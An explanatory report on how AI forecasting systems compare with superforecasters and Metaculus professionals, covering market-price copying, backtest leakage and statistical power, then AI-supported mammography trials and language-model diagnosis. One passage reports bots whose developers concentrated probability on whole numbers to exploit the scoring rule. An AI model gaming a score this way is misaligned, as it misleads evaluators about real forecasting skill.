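Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' forecasts, replied on 24 July with *Not So Fast*. *Not So Fast* criticises the comparison on several grounds, but the two organisations disagree less on some of them than the tone suggests.

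Good Judgment complains first that AI systems keep improving while the human baseline hasn't changed since 2024. The institute agrees that this makes the comparison less reliable. But an old baseline doesn't automatically favour AI, because the superforecasters' forecasts were up to date when they made them. They answered questions about 2024 and 2025 using the information available in 2024. The baseline's age matters because the chain of models gets longer each year, and because superforecasters may have improved since then, especially if they have started using AI, a possibility the institute raised in October 2025.

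Good Judgment also complained that the superforecasters could not work as they normally do. In April, it said they had too many questions, too little time and no teamwork. By July, it was saying that they had worked "largely alone, with minimal updating". The later wording is closer to the account by Karger and colleagues, in which the second half of the nine days was a group stage with shared forecasts and discussion. Each superforecaster had only 20 assigned questions, but a dataset question asked for a separate probability for each of eight dates, from a week to ten years ahead. Someone with ten questions of each type had to produce 90 probabilities, though nine days is not a severe limit for that.

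A few days of discussion among people who had just finished working alone also differs from the work of an established team that follows a question for months. Good Judgment cites randomised trials from the Good Judgment Project in which teams consistently beat individuals. The AI systems also submit one set of forecasts per round and can't revise it, so the lack of updating affects both sides.

Good Judgment objects most strongly to the questions. The institute had called market questions the better test of human-like skill in some ways, because they often require judgement about new, one-off events. Good Judgment pointed to two examples in the institute's footnotes: whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. A sports database or a temperature series would provide much of the information needed to answer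 either. Good Judgment made the same point in April, when the superforecasters were ahead on market questions, but it still called their lead "striking". If the questions are too easy a test for an AI win to mean much, then the superforecasters' earlier lead didn't mean much either.

The institute accepts part of this objection. In October 2025 it wrote that ForecastBench covers only one part of forecasting, because every question has a yes-or-no answer, and it has since announced questions that ask for a range of values. Another untested area is conditional forecasting, which asks how likely one event is if another happens first. A government choosing between policies needs these forecasts. According to Astral Codex Ten, the institute tested AI systems on such questions around late 2025 and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The experts the blog spoke to expected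 gradual improvement and thought AI was still behind top superforecasters. They were preparing a new benchmark to measure the gap.

Good Judgment also reports that language models have not matched superforecasters in its own client work, but it gives no scores and admits that the sample is small. Its other outside support has weakened since July, when it quoted Metaculus as saying that the Pro Forecasters had led AI "by a large margin" in every quarterly contest. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a lead too small to distinguish from chance.

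### What a copied price would score

The most awkward objection is that AIs may be copying the market prices that ForecastBench supplies with its market questions. GPT-4.5, the best AI in October 2025, had largely done so. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices, and half of them were within half a percentage point of the price. Good Judgment complained that nobody had checked whether the new leaders were doing the same.

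Forecasts can correlate highly with market prices without being copied from them. Market prices are usually good forecasts, so good forecasters who never looked at the market would still tend to agree with it. About half of ForecastBench's market questions have a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, and on those, almost any sensible forecast will be close to the price. Measuring how much a forecaster improves on the price is more useful than measuring the correlation.

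Dominus did this in August 2026, using 423,396 forecasts on resolved market questions. The difficulty adjustment already contains the answer. Subtracting the market's Brier score from a forecaster's gives zero if the forecaster submits the market price, a negative number if the forecaster does better, and a positive number if the forecaster does worse. Adding the average difficulty, which was 0.0769 on 11 August, and converting to the Brier Index (where higher is better) gives the score for copying the price:

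(1 − √0.0769) × 100 ≈ 72.3

This is the score for copying the price on the day the forecasts were due. The price that ForecastBench supplies is ten days older and therefore a bit less accurate. Its Brier score is worse by 0.0076 on average, which brings the score down to

(1 − √0.0845) × 100 ≈ 70.93

A system that only repeated the number in its instructions would score about 70.93. Of the 273 leaderboard entries, 204 scored no better.

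| Market questions, August 2026 | Brier score relative to the due-date price | Brier Index |
|---|---|---|
| Cassi | −0.0220 | 76.6 |
| Superforecasters | −0.0173 | 75.6 |
| Copying the due-date price | 0 | 72.3 |
| Copying the supplied price | +0.0076 | 70.9 |

Dominus then tested each of the 527 entries and found 442 significantly worse than the price. None was significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi and the superforecasters came closest, and both would have been significantly better without the correction (p = 0.004 and p = 0.017).

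The method agrees with what the Forecasting Research Institute has published. In October 2025, the institute said that it measured the difficulty of market questions by the market's Brier score, and the formula in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* has the same form. Adding 0.0769 to the superforecasters' −0.0173 gives 0.0596, which converts to the 75.6 displayed on the ForecastBench leaderboard.

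But Dominus describes the main result wrongly. The analysis says that 442 entries did worse than the price they "were handed", when the test actually used the price on the due date, which was ten days fresher. Some of the 442 may have matched or beaten the price in their instructions. For the same reason, Cassi and the superforecasters probably beat the supplied price by more than the table suggests, by roughly 0.030 and 0.025 if their questions were typical. Dominus did not test whether leads of that size would survive the correction. (For an AI that can search the web, the fresher price may be the right standard anyway, since it could look that price up.)

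Dominus also argues that Cassi's uncorrected result deserves attention because the institute had singled out the system three weeks earlier. But that was for doing well on market questions, and the August test used mostly the same kind of data from the same leaderboard, so the earlier selection doesn't remove the luck from the result. Using the uncorrected figure is easier to justify for the superforecasters, because the benchmark's designers chose them as the human standard before anyone had a score.

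Simple copying can't explain Cassi's place at the top, because its score is well above either copying line. Market prices could still account for much of that score. A system could beat a quiet platform's price without any insight of its own, by combining prices from several markets or by using a busy real-money exchange's price for the same question. To rule this out, Cassi would have to submit forecasts made without access to any market.

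The superforecasters had the market prices too. One of them wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." Both sides therefore started from the market, and Cassi improved on it by 0.0047 more than the superforecasters did. The 95% interval for the superforecasters alone runs from −0.0354 to −0.0016, about seven times as wide as that difference. Cassi does hold the lead on the leaderboard that the institute announced as a first, but that lead is almost no evidence of which side forecasts better.

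Ordinary models score much higher with the supplied price. The institute runs its own baseline models on the same questions with and without it. Dominus calculates that their median score was 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, where answering 50% every time scores 50. Even with the price, the models would have scored higher by repeating it unchanged.

The same analysis checked whether the superforecasters had answered questions on which the market was easier to beat. Entries tended to do better against the market when its price was close to 50%, as expected, since such prices leave more room for improvement. But the superforecasters' questions were balanced enough that correcting for this changed their result only from −0.0173 to −0.0179.

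Comparing scores from different dates can mislead. On market questions, the superforecasters' published Brier Index fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts and their performance relative to the market had not changed. The average difficulty had risen by 37% as new questions resolved, and the formula adds that average to everybody's score. In August, the superforecasters were a point behind Cassi, which scored 76.6, but comparing Cassi's score with their 80.3 from April would make them look well ahead. AI did improve between the two dates, since the best AI in April scored 75.8, slightly below the 76.3 that copying the due-date price would have earned at the time.

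### A test on interest rates

In July 2026 the Financial Times tried another way of separating forecasting from following market prices. It compared an AI forecasting system, the market and superforecasters on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions since November 2024. Good Judgment describes the test as a backtest, with controls meant to keep the AI from using anything it had learned after each decision.

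The AI did as well as the market but no better, and its written reasons suggest this was because it relied on the market's own forecasts. A week before the September 2025 meeting, it named two market-based trackers, CME FedWatch and Polymarket, as its starting points. Before the April 2026 meeting, it said it had relied heavily on such trackers. The newspaper concluded that the AI lacked the judgement to see where the market was wrong.

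Good Judgment says that superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these rate decisions. In September 2025, they put the chance of a cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI had dipped below 90%. The Fed cut rates, but the superforecasters' win was small. If the market was at 92%, its Brier score was only 0.0064 worse than theirs. Without a cut, their score would have been worse than the market's by 1 − 0.92², or about 0.154, which is 24 times as much. Forecasting 100% when the market is at 92% gives a better average score only if the forecaster is right more than 96% of the time, and one meeting can't show that.

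The test is also small. The Fed normally decides on rates eight times a year, so the test covered about 14 decisions, and the outcomes of many would have been nearly certain by the last week. Matching the market on so few, mostly predictable decisions is weak evidence that an AI has no judgement of its own.

Good Judgment draws a broader lesson, that an AI anchored to market trackers "structurally cannot" resist when markets overreact. Its example is the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023, when futures prices moved towards an end to the Fed's rate rises and superforecasters rightly did not follow, but no AI took part in that episode. A system that starts from the market price can still move away from it, as the superforecasters on ForecastBench did, and Cassi's result suggests that at least one system may do so successfully. The Financial Times test shows that the AI it used relied on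 the market for one kind of question.

### The next human round

The Forecasting Research Institute promised a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, along with new dataset questions. No results had appeared by early December. If current AI systems answer the same questions as the superforecasters in the same fortnight, the institute will be able to compare the two groups directly for the first time since 2024, without using a series of older models to link their results.

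A new round would not meet all of Good Judgment's objections. The company expects that repeating the old design would only produce another result that goes out of date. It wants a continuing contest in which forecasters can update their forecasts, with several question formats and topics chosen by real decision-makers. Hatch says both sides should have the same questions, start time, access to information and scoring rules. He also says Good Judgment has an open invitation to the leading AI companies to take part, which none had accepted when he wrote.

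## Testing both sides on the same questions

The most direct way to compare two forecasters is to give them the same questions at the same time, before anybody knows the outcomes. Since the summer of 2024, Metaculus has tested AI systems, which it calls bots, against a team of its Pro Forecasters in this way six times. The professionals have scored higher every time, but in 2026 their lead shrank to almost nothing.

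### How the Metaculus contest works

*Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) describes the round that ran from January to April 2026. Metaculus scored 173 bots on 297 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. It also gave about a third of the questions, chosen at random, to ten professionals, so 99 questions had forecasts from both sides.

The professionals had three days for each question, and could see one another's forecasts and discuss them in the comments. The bots answered in the last hour and a half, so both sides had much the same news. Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts, so the bots couldn't copy them, though some bots look up prediction markets.

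To choose its team of ten bots, Metaculus ranked all the bots on the 198 questions that the professionals did not answer. If it had taken the ten best on the questions both sides answered, it would have picked some bots because they were lucky on those questions. The professionals qualify on their earlier results. Metaculus has chosen the bots this way since early 2025. At the end of 2024, it compared the professionals with only the best bot.

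On a yes-or-no question, each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts. On a multiple-choice question, it is the median for each option, rescaled so that the options add up to 100%. For numeric questions, Metaculus averages the members' probability distributions. It then works out a head-to-head score for each question:

head-to-head score = 100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ professionals' probability)

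Both probabilities are for the outcome that occurred, and numeric questions use an equivalent formula. A score of zero means the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

Suppose the bots give an event a 40% chance and the professionals give it 50%. If the event happens, the bots score 100 × ln(0.4/0.5), or −22. If it doesn't, they score 100 × ln(0.6/0.5), or +18, because they gave 60% to the correct outcome. If 50% was the right probability, the bots lose an average of only 2 points per question for being ten percentage points off, while luck moves each result about 20 points from that average.

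Because luck affects the scores so much, the comparison is much more precise when both sides answer the same questions. On this scale, a forecaster who always gives the likelier outcome 80%, and is right 80% of the time, has a logarithmic score with a standard deviation of about 55 points per question. If two such forecasters answered different questions, the difference between their scores would have a standard deviation of 55 × √2, or 78 points. If they answered the same questions, a surprising outcome would lower both scores, and with a correlation of 0.95 the standard deviation of the difference would be 55 × √(2 × 0.05), or 17 points. A test with separate questions would need 20 times as many questions to be equally precise. In spring 2026, the standard deviation of the difference between the two teams' scores was about 18 points.

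### The six results

The p-values in the table are two-sided, which means they count gaps in either direction.

| Round | Shared questions | Bots' average score | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | – | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 0.036 |
| October–December 2024 | 96 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 0.079 |
| January–March 2025 | – | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 0.001 |
| April–June 2025 | 93 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 | 0.00001 |
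| Spring 2026 | 99 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | 0.49 |
| Summer 2026 | – | −0.26 | −6.6 to 6.1 (estimated) | 0.935 |

A score of −20.03 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome 18% less probability than the professionals did, for example 41% where the professionals said 50%. A score of −0.26 means they typically gave it 0.3% less.

Over the first four results, the bots did not gain on the professionals and if anything fell further behind, although the bots were clearly improving. Metaculus kept one simple bot, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, in the contest with few changes, and it fell from 4th out of 55 bots in the first round to 82nd out of 96 in the fourth. But the first two rounds had only yes-or-no questions, and the bots did badly on the multiple-choice and numeric questions that Metaculus added in 2025. The professionals had probably improved too, since they had practised as a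 team and had better AI research tools. They told Metaculus that learning to work together had helped them more than the tools.

The score rose by 18.8 points between the fourth and fifth rounds, far too much to be luck. The rise is about four times its standard error (the typical size of the error that chance produces). In spring 2026 the bots led by 3.5 points on numeric questions but trailed by 2.5 on yes-or-no questions and by 5 on multiple-choice questions. Wilson advises against putting much weight on these figures, because there were only 27 numeric questions and nine multiple-choice ones.

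Part of the lead on numeric questions may come from a scoring trick. Some developers noticed that certain quantities, such as the number of aircraft Airbus delivers in a month, can only be whole numbers. They had their bots put all the probability on whole numbers, which raised their scores without making the forecasts more useful. A person entering a forecast by hand can't easily do this. Metaculus changed the format of such questions when it found them, so the trick probably doesn't account for the whole lead.

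### What a lead of 0.26 points can tell us

Wilson reported the summer result on 1 December 2026, with a p-value of 0.935. A p-value is calculated by assuming that the teams are equal, so this one doesn't mean there is a 93.5% chance that they are.

The p-value is still useful because it reveals how precise the test was. With a normal distribution, a result lands at least 0.082 standard errors from the centre 93.5% of the time. A gap of 0.26 points must therefore be about 0.082 standard errors, which gives

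standard error ≈ 0.26 ÷ 0.082 ≈ 3.2 points

The 95% interval, about two standard errors either way, runs from about −6.6 to 6.1. When the professionals gave the actual outcome a 50% chance, the bots' typical forecast could be anywhere from 47% to 53%.

Wilson's other p-value provides a check. The score changed by 0.99 points between spring and summer, with a p-value of 0.784. The spring interval implies a standard error of 1.8, so the standard error of the change should be √(1.8² + 3.2²), or about 3.7. A change of 0.99 is then 0.27 standard errors, which gives a p-value of about 0.79, very close to the published figure.

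The summer score is closer to zero than the spring one, but it is weaker evidence that the teams are equal. The spring result ruled out a professional lead of more than about 5 points, while the summer result leaves open a lead of up to 6.6. If the summer round also had about 100 shared questions, the difference between the teams' scores on each question had a standard deviation of 32 points, compared with 18 in spring. A few big misses can cause such a wide spread. If the bots give an event a 1% chance, the professionals give it 10% and it happens, the bots score −230 on that question. This lowers an average over 99 questions by 2.3 points, which is more than the gap in either of the 2026 rounds.

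*AI Forecasting in 2026*, Metaculus's review of its own analyses, estimates that leading models gain about 0.9 points a month on a closely related scale. At that rate, the summer interval ranges from the bots being seven months behind the professionals to nearly seven months ahead.

A test this noisy would also miss most real differences. If one side were truly 3 points better, a round with a standard error of 3.2 points would have only about a 15% chance of producing a statistically significant result. The true lead would have to be about 9 points for that chance to reach 80%.

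Combining the two 2026 rounds, with more weight on the more precise one, gives a score of −1.0 and an interval from −4.1 to 2.1. This assumes the true gap was the same in both seasons, which is doubtful because developers keep updating their bots. On that assumption, the professionals were more likely ahead than behind, but not by much.

### Superiority, non-inferiority and equivalence

Wilson tested whether the teams performed differently. Showing that the bots have caught up requires a different test, in which researchers fix a margin in advance for how far the bots can trail and still count as having caught up.

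A margin of 3 points seems reasonable here. One side trails by that much when it gives the actual outcome a probability of 60% and the other side gives it 61.8%. The margin also corresponds to about three months of AI progress. With this margin, the possible claims are as follows.

| Test | Claim | What the interval has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Superiority | The bots are better | All of it is above 0 |
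| Non-inferiority | The bots are at most slightly worse | All of it is above −3 |
| Equivalence | The two sides are equal for practical purposes | All of it is between −3 and 3 |

A hospital or ministry that wants to save money may need only non-inferiority. If a bot costs a few dollars per forecast and a panel costs thousands, the bot doesn't have to be better than the panel, and it would do no harm if it were much better. A claim of parity requires equivalence, so the test also has to rule out a large lead for the bots.

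Statisticians usually test for non-inferiority and equivalence with a 90% interval, which allows a 5% chance of error at each end. That interval is −4.3 to 1.8 for spring 2026 and about −5.6 to 5.0 for summer. With a margin of 3 points, neither round establishes any of the three claims.

With a margin of 5 points, though, the spring round would have established both non-inferiority and equivalence. That is not an absurd margin, since the professionals had led by 20 points a year earlier, but choosing it now, after seeing an interval that ends at −4.3, would be fitting the margin to the result. Wilson was right to warn in the spring analysis against treating the result as a tie.

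### How many questions would establish parity?

Suppose the two sides really are equal, and the testers want an 80% chance of showing it. Call the margin δ and the standard deviation of the score on one question s. Each end of the 90% interval is 1.645 standard errors from the average. The average itself will also be off by some amount, and there is an 80% chance that it will be within 1.28 standard errors of zero. The margin therefore has to be at least 1.645 + 1.28, or about 2.93, standard errors wide. The standard error is s/√n for n questions, so

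n ≈ 2.93² × s²/δ² ≈ 8.6 × (s/δ)²

| Margin | Questions needed with spring's variation (s = 18) | Questions needed with summer's estimated variation (s = 32) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 110 | 350 |
| 3 points | 310 | 975 |
| 1 point | 2,800 | 8,800 |

If the bots are actually 1 point worse, showing that they are within 3 points is harder because the true gap is closer to that limit. The number of questions needed rises to about 500 with spring's variation and to nearly 1,600 with summer's.

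Metaculus now runs three rounds a year with about 100 shared questions each, so collecting 975 would take more than three years. By then the answer would be out of date, because bots improving at 0.9 points a month would have gained about 30 points on the professionals, unless the professionals improved too. It would be better to ask several hundred questions in a single season. The bots already answer about 300, so the main obstacle is the professionals' time. If ten professionals each spent an hour per question, 975 questions would take them 9,750 hours in total.

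All these figures assume independent questions, so a test full of related ones would need more.

### The best of several hundred

On a leaderboard of individual bots, the winner's luck becomes a problem again, and it grows with the number of entrants.

Suppose all entrants are equally skilled and each one's average score has a standard error of 3 points, which is about right for a bot or a professional on 99 questions. If their luck is independent, the top scorer will on average appear 4.6 points better than it is among ten entrants, 6.7 points better among 50, and 8.6 points better among 300. In practice the effect is smaller, because bots built on the same models make the same mistakes and many entrants are too weak to win even with luck. Even so, a lead of a few points at the top of a long leaderboard is very weak evidence of greater skill.

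In the spring contest, for example, Metaculus picked its ten bots on one set of questions and then scored every bot on another. Only six of the ten were among the ten best bots on the second set. Chance could explain why the other four dropped out, since we should expect some change in the ranking when the entrants are closely matched and there are few questions.

Metaculus deals with such luck by retesting the winners on new questions. Dominus instead demanded stronger evidence because ForecastBench had 527 entries. Cassi's lead over the market price therefore didn't count as significant, despite a p-value of 0.004. If all 527 entries had been exactly as good as the market price, about two would have done that well by luck.

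The Metaculus Cup is an open contest of this kind, and an AI won it for the first time on 5 September 2026. Other AIs came second and fifth, and humans came third and fourth. The Hindustan Times reported the win as AI overtaking humans in another domain of intelligence. Jeffrey Liang spent under 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on the winning bot, which beat four start-ups that had together raised more than $15 million.

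In the previous Cup, humans had taken the first two places and Preseen's system the third. According to Astral Codex Ten, a season has about fifty questions, half as many as the contest with the professionals, so luck has more influence and the order of the first five could easily have been different.

Hundreds of people and bots enter the Cup, but far fewer have a realistic chance of winning. In summer 2025, one of Metaculus's simple bots came 37th out of 551. It was also 37th among the 51 entrants who had answered more than three-quarters of the questions, so everyone who beat it was in that group. If half of the serious contenders in 2026 were AIs, and they were as good as the humans, there would be a 50% chance of AIs taking at least three of the top five places. If only a fifth were AIs, the chance would be about 5%, so the result would be much more impressive.

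The humans in the Cup were also not necessarily the best in the world, as the Hindustan Times points out. Entrants earn more points the longer their forecasts stay close to the truth, which helps bots that can check the news at any hour. However, bots are not eligible for prizes, according to *Announcing Metaculus Summer 2026 FutureEval Bot Tournament* (2026), so the companies had less reason to enter their best systems. De Neufville, whose company competes in the Cup, reasonably describes such results as more like exhibition matches than stringent head-to-head tests. The Cup shows that some AIs can compete with the top human entrants in an open tournament, but a single season isn't enough to show that they are better.

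Astral Codex Ten based its claim that AI forecasters "equal or beat" top humans partly on the Cup. The contest with the professionals is the better test, and its results are compatible with "equal" but don't support "beat".

The individual rankings from the summer contest with the professionals look worse for AI than the team result. Four of the ten professionals finished above all 274 bots, and six were in the top ten. Chance should have favoured the bots, since the best of 274 gets a bigger boost from luck than the best of ten. The rankings are therefore quite good evidence that the best professionals were still ahead of any single bot.

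It is not conclusive, because the four were also to some degree the luckiest of the ten, and because Metaculus ranks forecasters by total points, so a good forecaster who misses questions can rank lower. In spring, one of Preseen's bots had an average score that would have put it fifth, among the professionals, but it answered only 71 of the 99 questions and finished 15th. The trend also clearly favours the bots. All ten professionals finished above every bot in the second quarter of 2025, but only nine did in spring 2026.

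A team of bots can draw with a team of professionals even if each bot is worse than most of the professionals, because averaging helps a team more when its members make different mistakes. In spring, the best bot scored −4.5 against the professional team, while the team of ten bots scored −1.25. The professionals saw and discussed one another's forecasts, so their forecasts may have been more alike and taking the median may have helped them less. But adding more bots doesn't help indefinitely. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, because most were much weaker than the top ten.

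The date of the crossover also depends on which AI forecasters are compared with the professionals. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI models would pass the professionals by mid-2027, but this projection was for single models with a standard prompt, which are weaker than the team of ten bots.

### Why tests on past questions mislead

Most claims that AI had matched the best human forecasters before 2026 came from backtests, in which researchers give a system questions whose outcomes are already known and try to keep those outcomes from it. Backtests take hours instead of months and can include thousands of questions. They also let a developer change one instruction and rerun the same questions, which is impossible with human forecasters because they would remember the answers.

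A language model can also draw on the outcomes if they were in its training data. Developers publish a training cutoff, the date when that data should end, but the date can be wrong or unclear. Telling the model to ignore the outcomes doesn't work. *AI Forecasting in 2026* cites a paper that found a 52% gap in Brier scores when models had to answer as if an outcome were unknown.

Search can also leak information. Most forecasting systems read the news, so a backtest has to limit their searches to pages from before the question's date. Search engines often get those dates wrong, and a page published in March may include an update from June. Even a correctly dated page can reveal later events by appearing in the results. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, by Paleka and colleagues, shows a date-limited search that returned an article about how the US Electoral College works.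 The article was relevant to the search only because of the events of 6 January 2021, which the system was not supposed to know about, so a filter that checks the text for the outcome would not have caught it.

The choice of questions can also reveal the answers. If researchers in 2026 built a backtest from questions that had already resolved, they could include "Will a human set foot on Mars by 2030?" only if somebody had already landed there, because a "no" would not be certain until 2030. A system that knew when the test was built could answer "yes" without knowing anything about space travel. Paleka and colleagues recommend using only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test.

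A subtler version arises when researchers write their questions from later news reports. Suppose a company closes in 2024. Journalists write less about it in 2025, so a program that turns 2025 news into questions will produce few about it. A forecaster in 2024 might have faced many questions about how the company would do the next year, including some with surprising answers. The backtest leaves most of these out, so its questions about companies are disproportionately about those that survived.

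Small leaks matter because the claimed victories were narrow. If a system would have said 50% and a leak lets it answer with certainty, its squared error on that question falls by 0.25. The number of leaks needed to explain a lead is therefore easy to estimate:

share of questions with a leak ≈ lead in Brier score ÷ 0.25

In 2024, Phan and colleagues tested a recalibrated model on 177 Metaculus questions, and it beat the human crowd by 0.0018. Leaks on 0.7% of the questions, or between one and two of them, would account for that lead. *AI Forecasting in 2026* calls such leaks plausible, because there was confusion about the model's cutoff date and Google had misdated some articles. A leak would explain why Halawi couldn't repeat the result on other questions, but luck would also explain it, because the lead was so small.

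Alur and colleagues took more care with the AIA Forecaster, which led the superforecasters by 0.003. They found leaks in 1.65% of the search results, but a system reads many results for each question. If it reads 50, and leaks are spread evenly, 57% of questions will have at least one. Leaks probably cluster on a few questions, and many may give only a weak hint, so the true effect could be much smaller. Even so, complete leaks on only 1.2% of questions would account for the whole lead.

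The same researchers also tested the system live on 64 prediction-market questions in August 2025. Its Brier score was 0.1002, but they acknowledged that 64 questions were too few to distinguish its accuracy from the market's, and no superforecasters took part. On a larger set of questions from busy markets, the system did worse than the market price, though averaging the two gave a better forecast than the price alone. The paper's claim to have "verifiably" reached expert level is therefore too strong, although Metaculus thinks its case was the best among the papers Metaculus reviewed.

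Backtests can still be useful to developers. If leaks affect two versions of a system equally, comparing them may still be informative, and several systems developed with strict backtests later did well in live contests. But when the humans made their forecasts before the outcome was known, a leak helps only the AI. If the AI loses despite this advantage, the backtest is strong evidence that the humans are better, but a narrow win for the AI proves little.

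Live tests avoid these problems, but they can only cover events that happen soon. The questions in the Metaculus Cup resolve within about four months. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI forecasting company Mantic, told the Hindustan Times that human judgement still has an edge on questions about events years away. Nobody has been able to test this properly, because good AI forecasters have not existed for long enough.

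## Judging when outcomes come late or experts must grade

A forecast of next month's election can be checked once the votes are counted, but a diagnosis may take years to prove right or wrong, and no later event will show whether a legal memo was good. Researchers who compare AI with experts in such fields must choose a substitute for the outcome. In medicine they usually choose a biopsy or a period of follow-up, and for professional work they ask other experts to judge it. The choice can favour either the AI or the experts, sometimes by enough to change which of them scores higher.

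### Biopsies, follow-up and reader studies

The reference standard in a diagnostic study is the procedure that determines the correct answer. For a suspicious spot on a mammogram (an X-ray of the breast), it is normally a biopsy. Doctors do not perform biopsies on women whose mammograms look normal, so researchers wait, often for two years, to see whether a cancer is diagnosed.

This causes trouble when researchers test an AI on old mammograms, because the radiologists' original decisions determined who had a biopsy. Suppose 100 women in a screening programme had cancer. The radiologists recalled 75 of them, and biopsies confirmed the disease. Of the 25 they missed, 10 were diagnosed within two years. An AI that later reads the same images flags 65 of the 75 and 15 of the 25, so it finds 80 cancers to the radiologists' 75. But if only 6 of those 15 are among the 10 that were diagnosed, the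 other nine count as false alarms, and the AI is credited with 71 cancers to the radiologists' 75.

In a reader study, researchers instead collect images whose diagnoses they already know and ask radiologists to read them afresh. These collections usually contain far more cancers than a clinic would see, which can change whether AI or radiologists score better, and the radiologists know that no patient depends on their answers. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, describes one such study in which radiologists working without AI had a specificity of 77%. The figure was 98.5% in a large Swedish screening trial. Harder images or a different cut-off may explain part of the difference. But radiologists who recalled 23% of healthy women would overwhelm a screening programme, so the radiologists in the study probably behaved differently than they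 do at work.

The same recommendations cite a review of 16 studies in which how AI compared with radiologists depended on the type of study. In reader studies of ordinary digital mammograms, AI had an area under the ROC curve of 0.87, compared with 0.81 for radiologists. When researchers compared AI with the original readings of mammograms from women screened one after another, AI and the radiologists performed about equally. The first design probably favours the AI, and the second probably favours the radiologists. Somebody checking Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 forecast that AI would outperform radiologists within five years could have reached different conclusions depending on which type of study they used.

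### The Swedish mammography trial

A randomised trial avoids both problems. Researchers randomly assign each patient to one kind of judgement or the other, then compare what happens to the two groups. They don't have to know which judgement was right about each image, because two large random groups should contain nearly the same number of cancers.

The Swedish trial, MASAI, randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites between April 2021 and December 2022. In one group, two radiologists read every mammogram, as is standard in Sweden. In the other, a program called Transpara first gave each mammogram a risk score. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, one radiologist then read those with low or intermediate scores, and two read those with high scores. The program also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

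*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found and the workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and Josefsson, 2026) added the follow-up. Interval cancers are those that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last round. The table's counts of interval cancers and false alarms are calculated from the published figures.

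| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

AI-supported reading found 29% more cancers per woman screened, with almost the same number of false alarms and 44% fewer readings. The difference in cancers found was statistically significant in the full trial (p = 0.0021). *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women had shown a lead of about 20%, which fell just short of significance at the usual 5% level (p = 0.052).

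The trial's main purpose was to check that AI-supported reading didn't lead to more interval cancers. The researchers had set a non-inferiority margin of 20% in advance. The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The upper end is just inside the margin, so AI-supported reading passed, but the trial didn't show that it reduces interval cancers.

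Interval cancers are also an imperfect count of reading errors. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (2025), Subelack, Morant and colleagues had radiologists re-examine the screening mammograms of 119 women in Switzerland who later had an interval cancer. The radiologists could see nothing wrong on 82 of them (69%), even in hindsight. If the share was similar in Sweden, only about 29 of the 93 interval cancers in the double-reading group had been visible at screening. The 20% margin allowed about 19 more interval cancers. If all of those were visible misses, such misses would have risen by nearly two-thirds, though there was no sign of this in the trial.

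The sensitivity figures also need care. Screening found 338 of the 420 known cancers in the AI-supported group and 262 of the 355 in the other. Women were assigned to the groups at random, so a gap as large as 65 in known cancers would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. More likely, AI-supported reading found cancers of a kind that were still undetected in the other group two years later.

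Some of the extra cancers would have caused illness eventually, and the women gained from early treatment. Others might never have caused harm, in which case finding them led only to unnecessary treatment. Both kinds count as successes in the sensitivity figure. Hernström and colleagues report that the extra invasive cancers were mostly small ones that had not reached the lymph nodes, and that about half of the extra cancers that had not yet spread into surrounding tissue were high grade. This suggests that many were worth finding. Later screening rounds could provide better evidence. If the extra cancers were simply caught early, those rounds should find fewer cancers in the AI-supported group.

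MASAI compares radiologists who had AI with radiologists who didn't, and at least one radiologist read every mammogram in both groups. So the result could be excellent even if the program alone would do worse than a radiologist. Jessie Gommers, the lead author, is careful about this in AJMC's *Change is Coming*, where she says the results potentially justify using AI to ease radiologists' workloads.

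Another Swedish study, by Karin Dembrower and colleagues at the Karolinska Institute, came closer to a direct comparison. It found that AI alone was on par with two radiologists, according to the radiology news site AuntMinnie. The radiologists read the mammograms without seeing the AI's results. Any mammogram the AI scored above a set level went to a conference of radiologists, even if neither reader had flagged it. A cancer that only the AI noticed could therefore be confirmed, which is impossible with old records. But radiologists still discussed the flagged cases, so "AI alone" replaced only the two readings, not the whole decision to recall a woman.

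### Language models and physicians

Language models can attempt diagnosis in general, not only a narrow task like mammography. The most striking claim for them came from Microsoft's *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), which turned 304 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into interactive exercises. The diagnostician sees two or three sentences about a patient and can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A language model with the full case file acts as gatekeeper and reveals only what the diagnostician asks for. If the diagnostician orders a test that the original doctors never ran, the gatekeeper makes up a plausible result.

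Another language model, OpenAI's o3, compared each answer with the published diagnosis and scored it on a five-point scale, with 4 or 5 counting as correct. In Microsoft's own system, a model plays five doctors who debate the case. One argues against the leading diagnosis and another objects to wasteful tests.

| | Correct diagnoses | Average cost of tests and visits |
|---|---|---|
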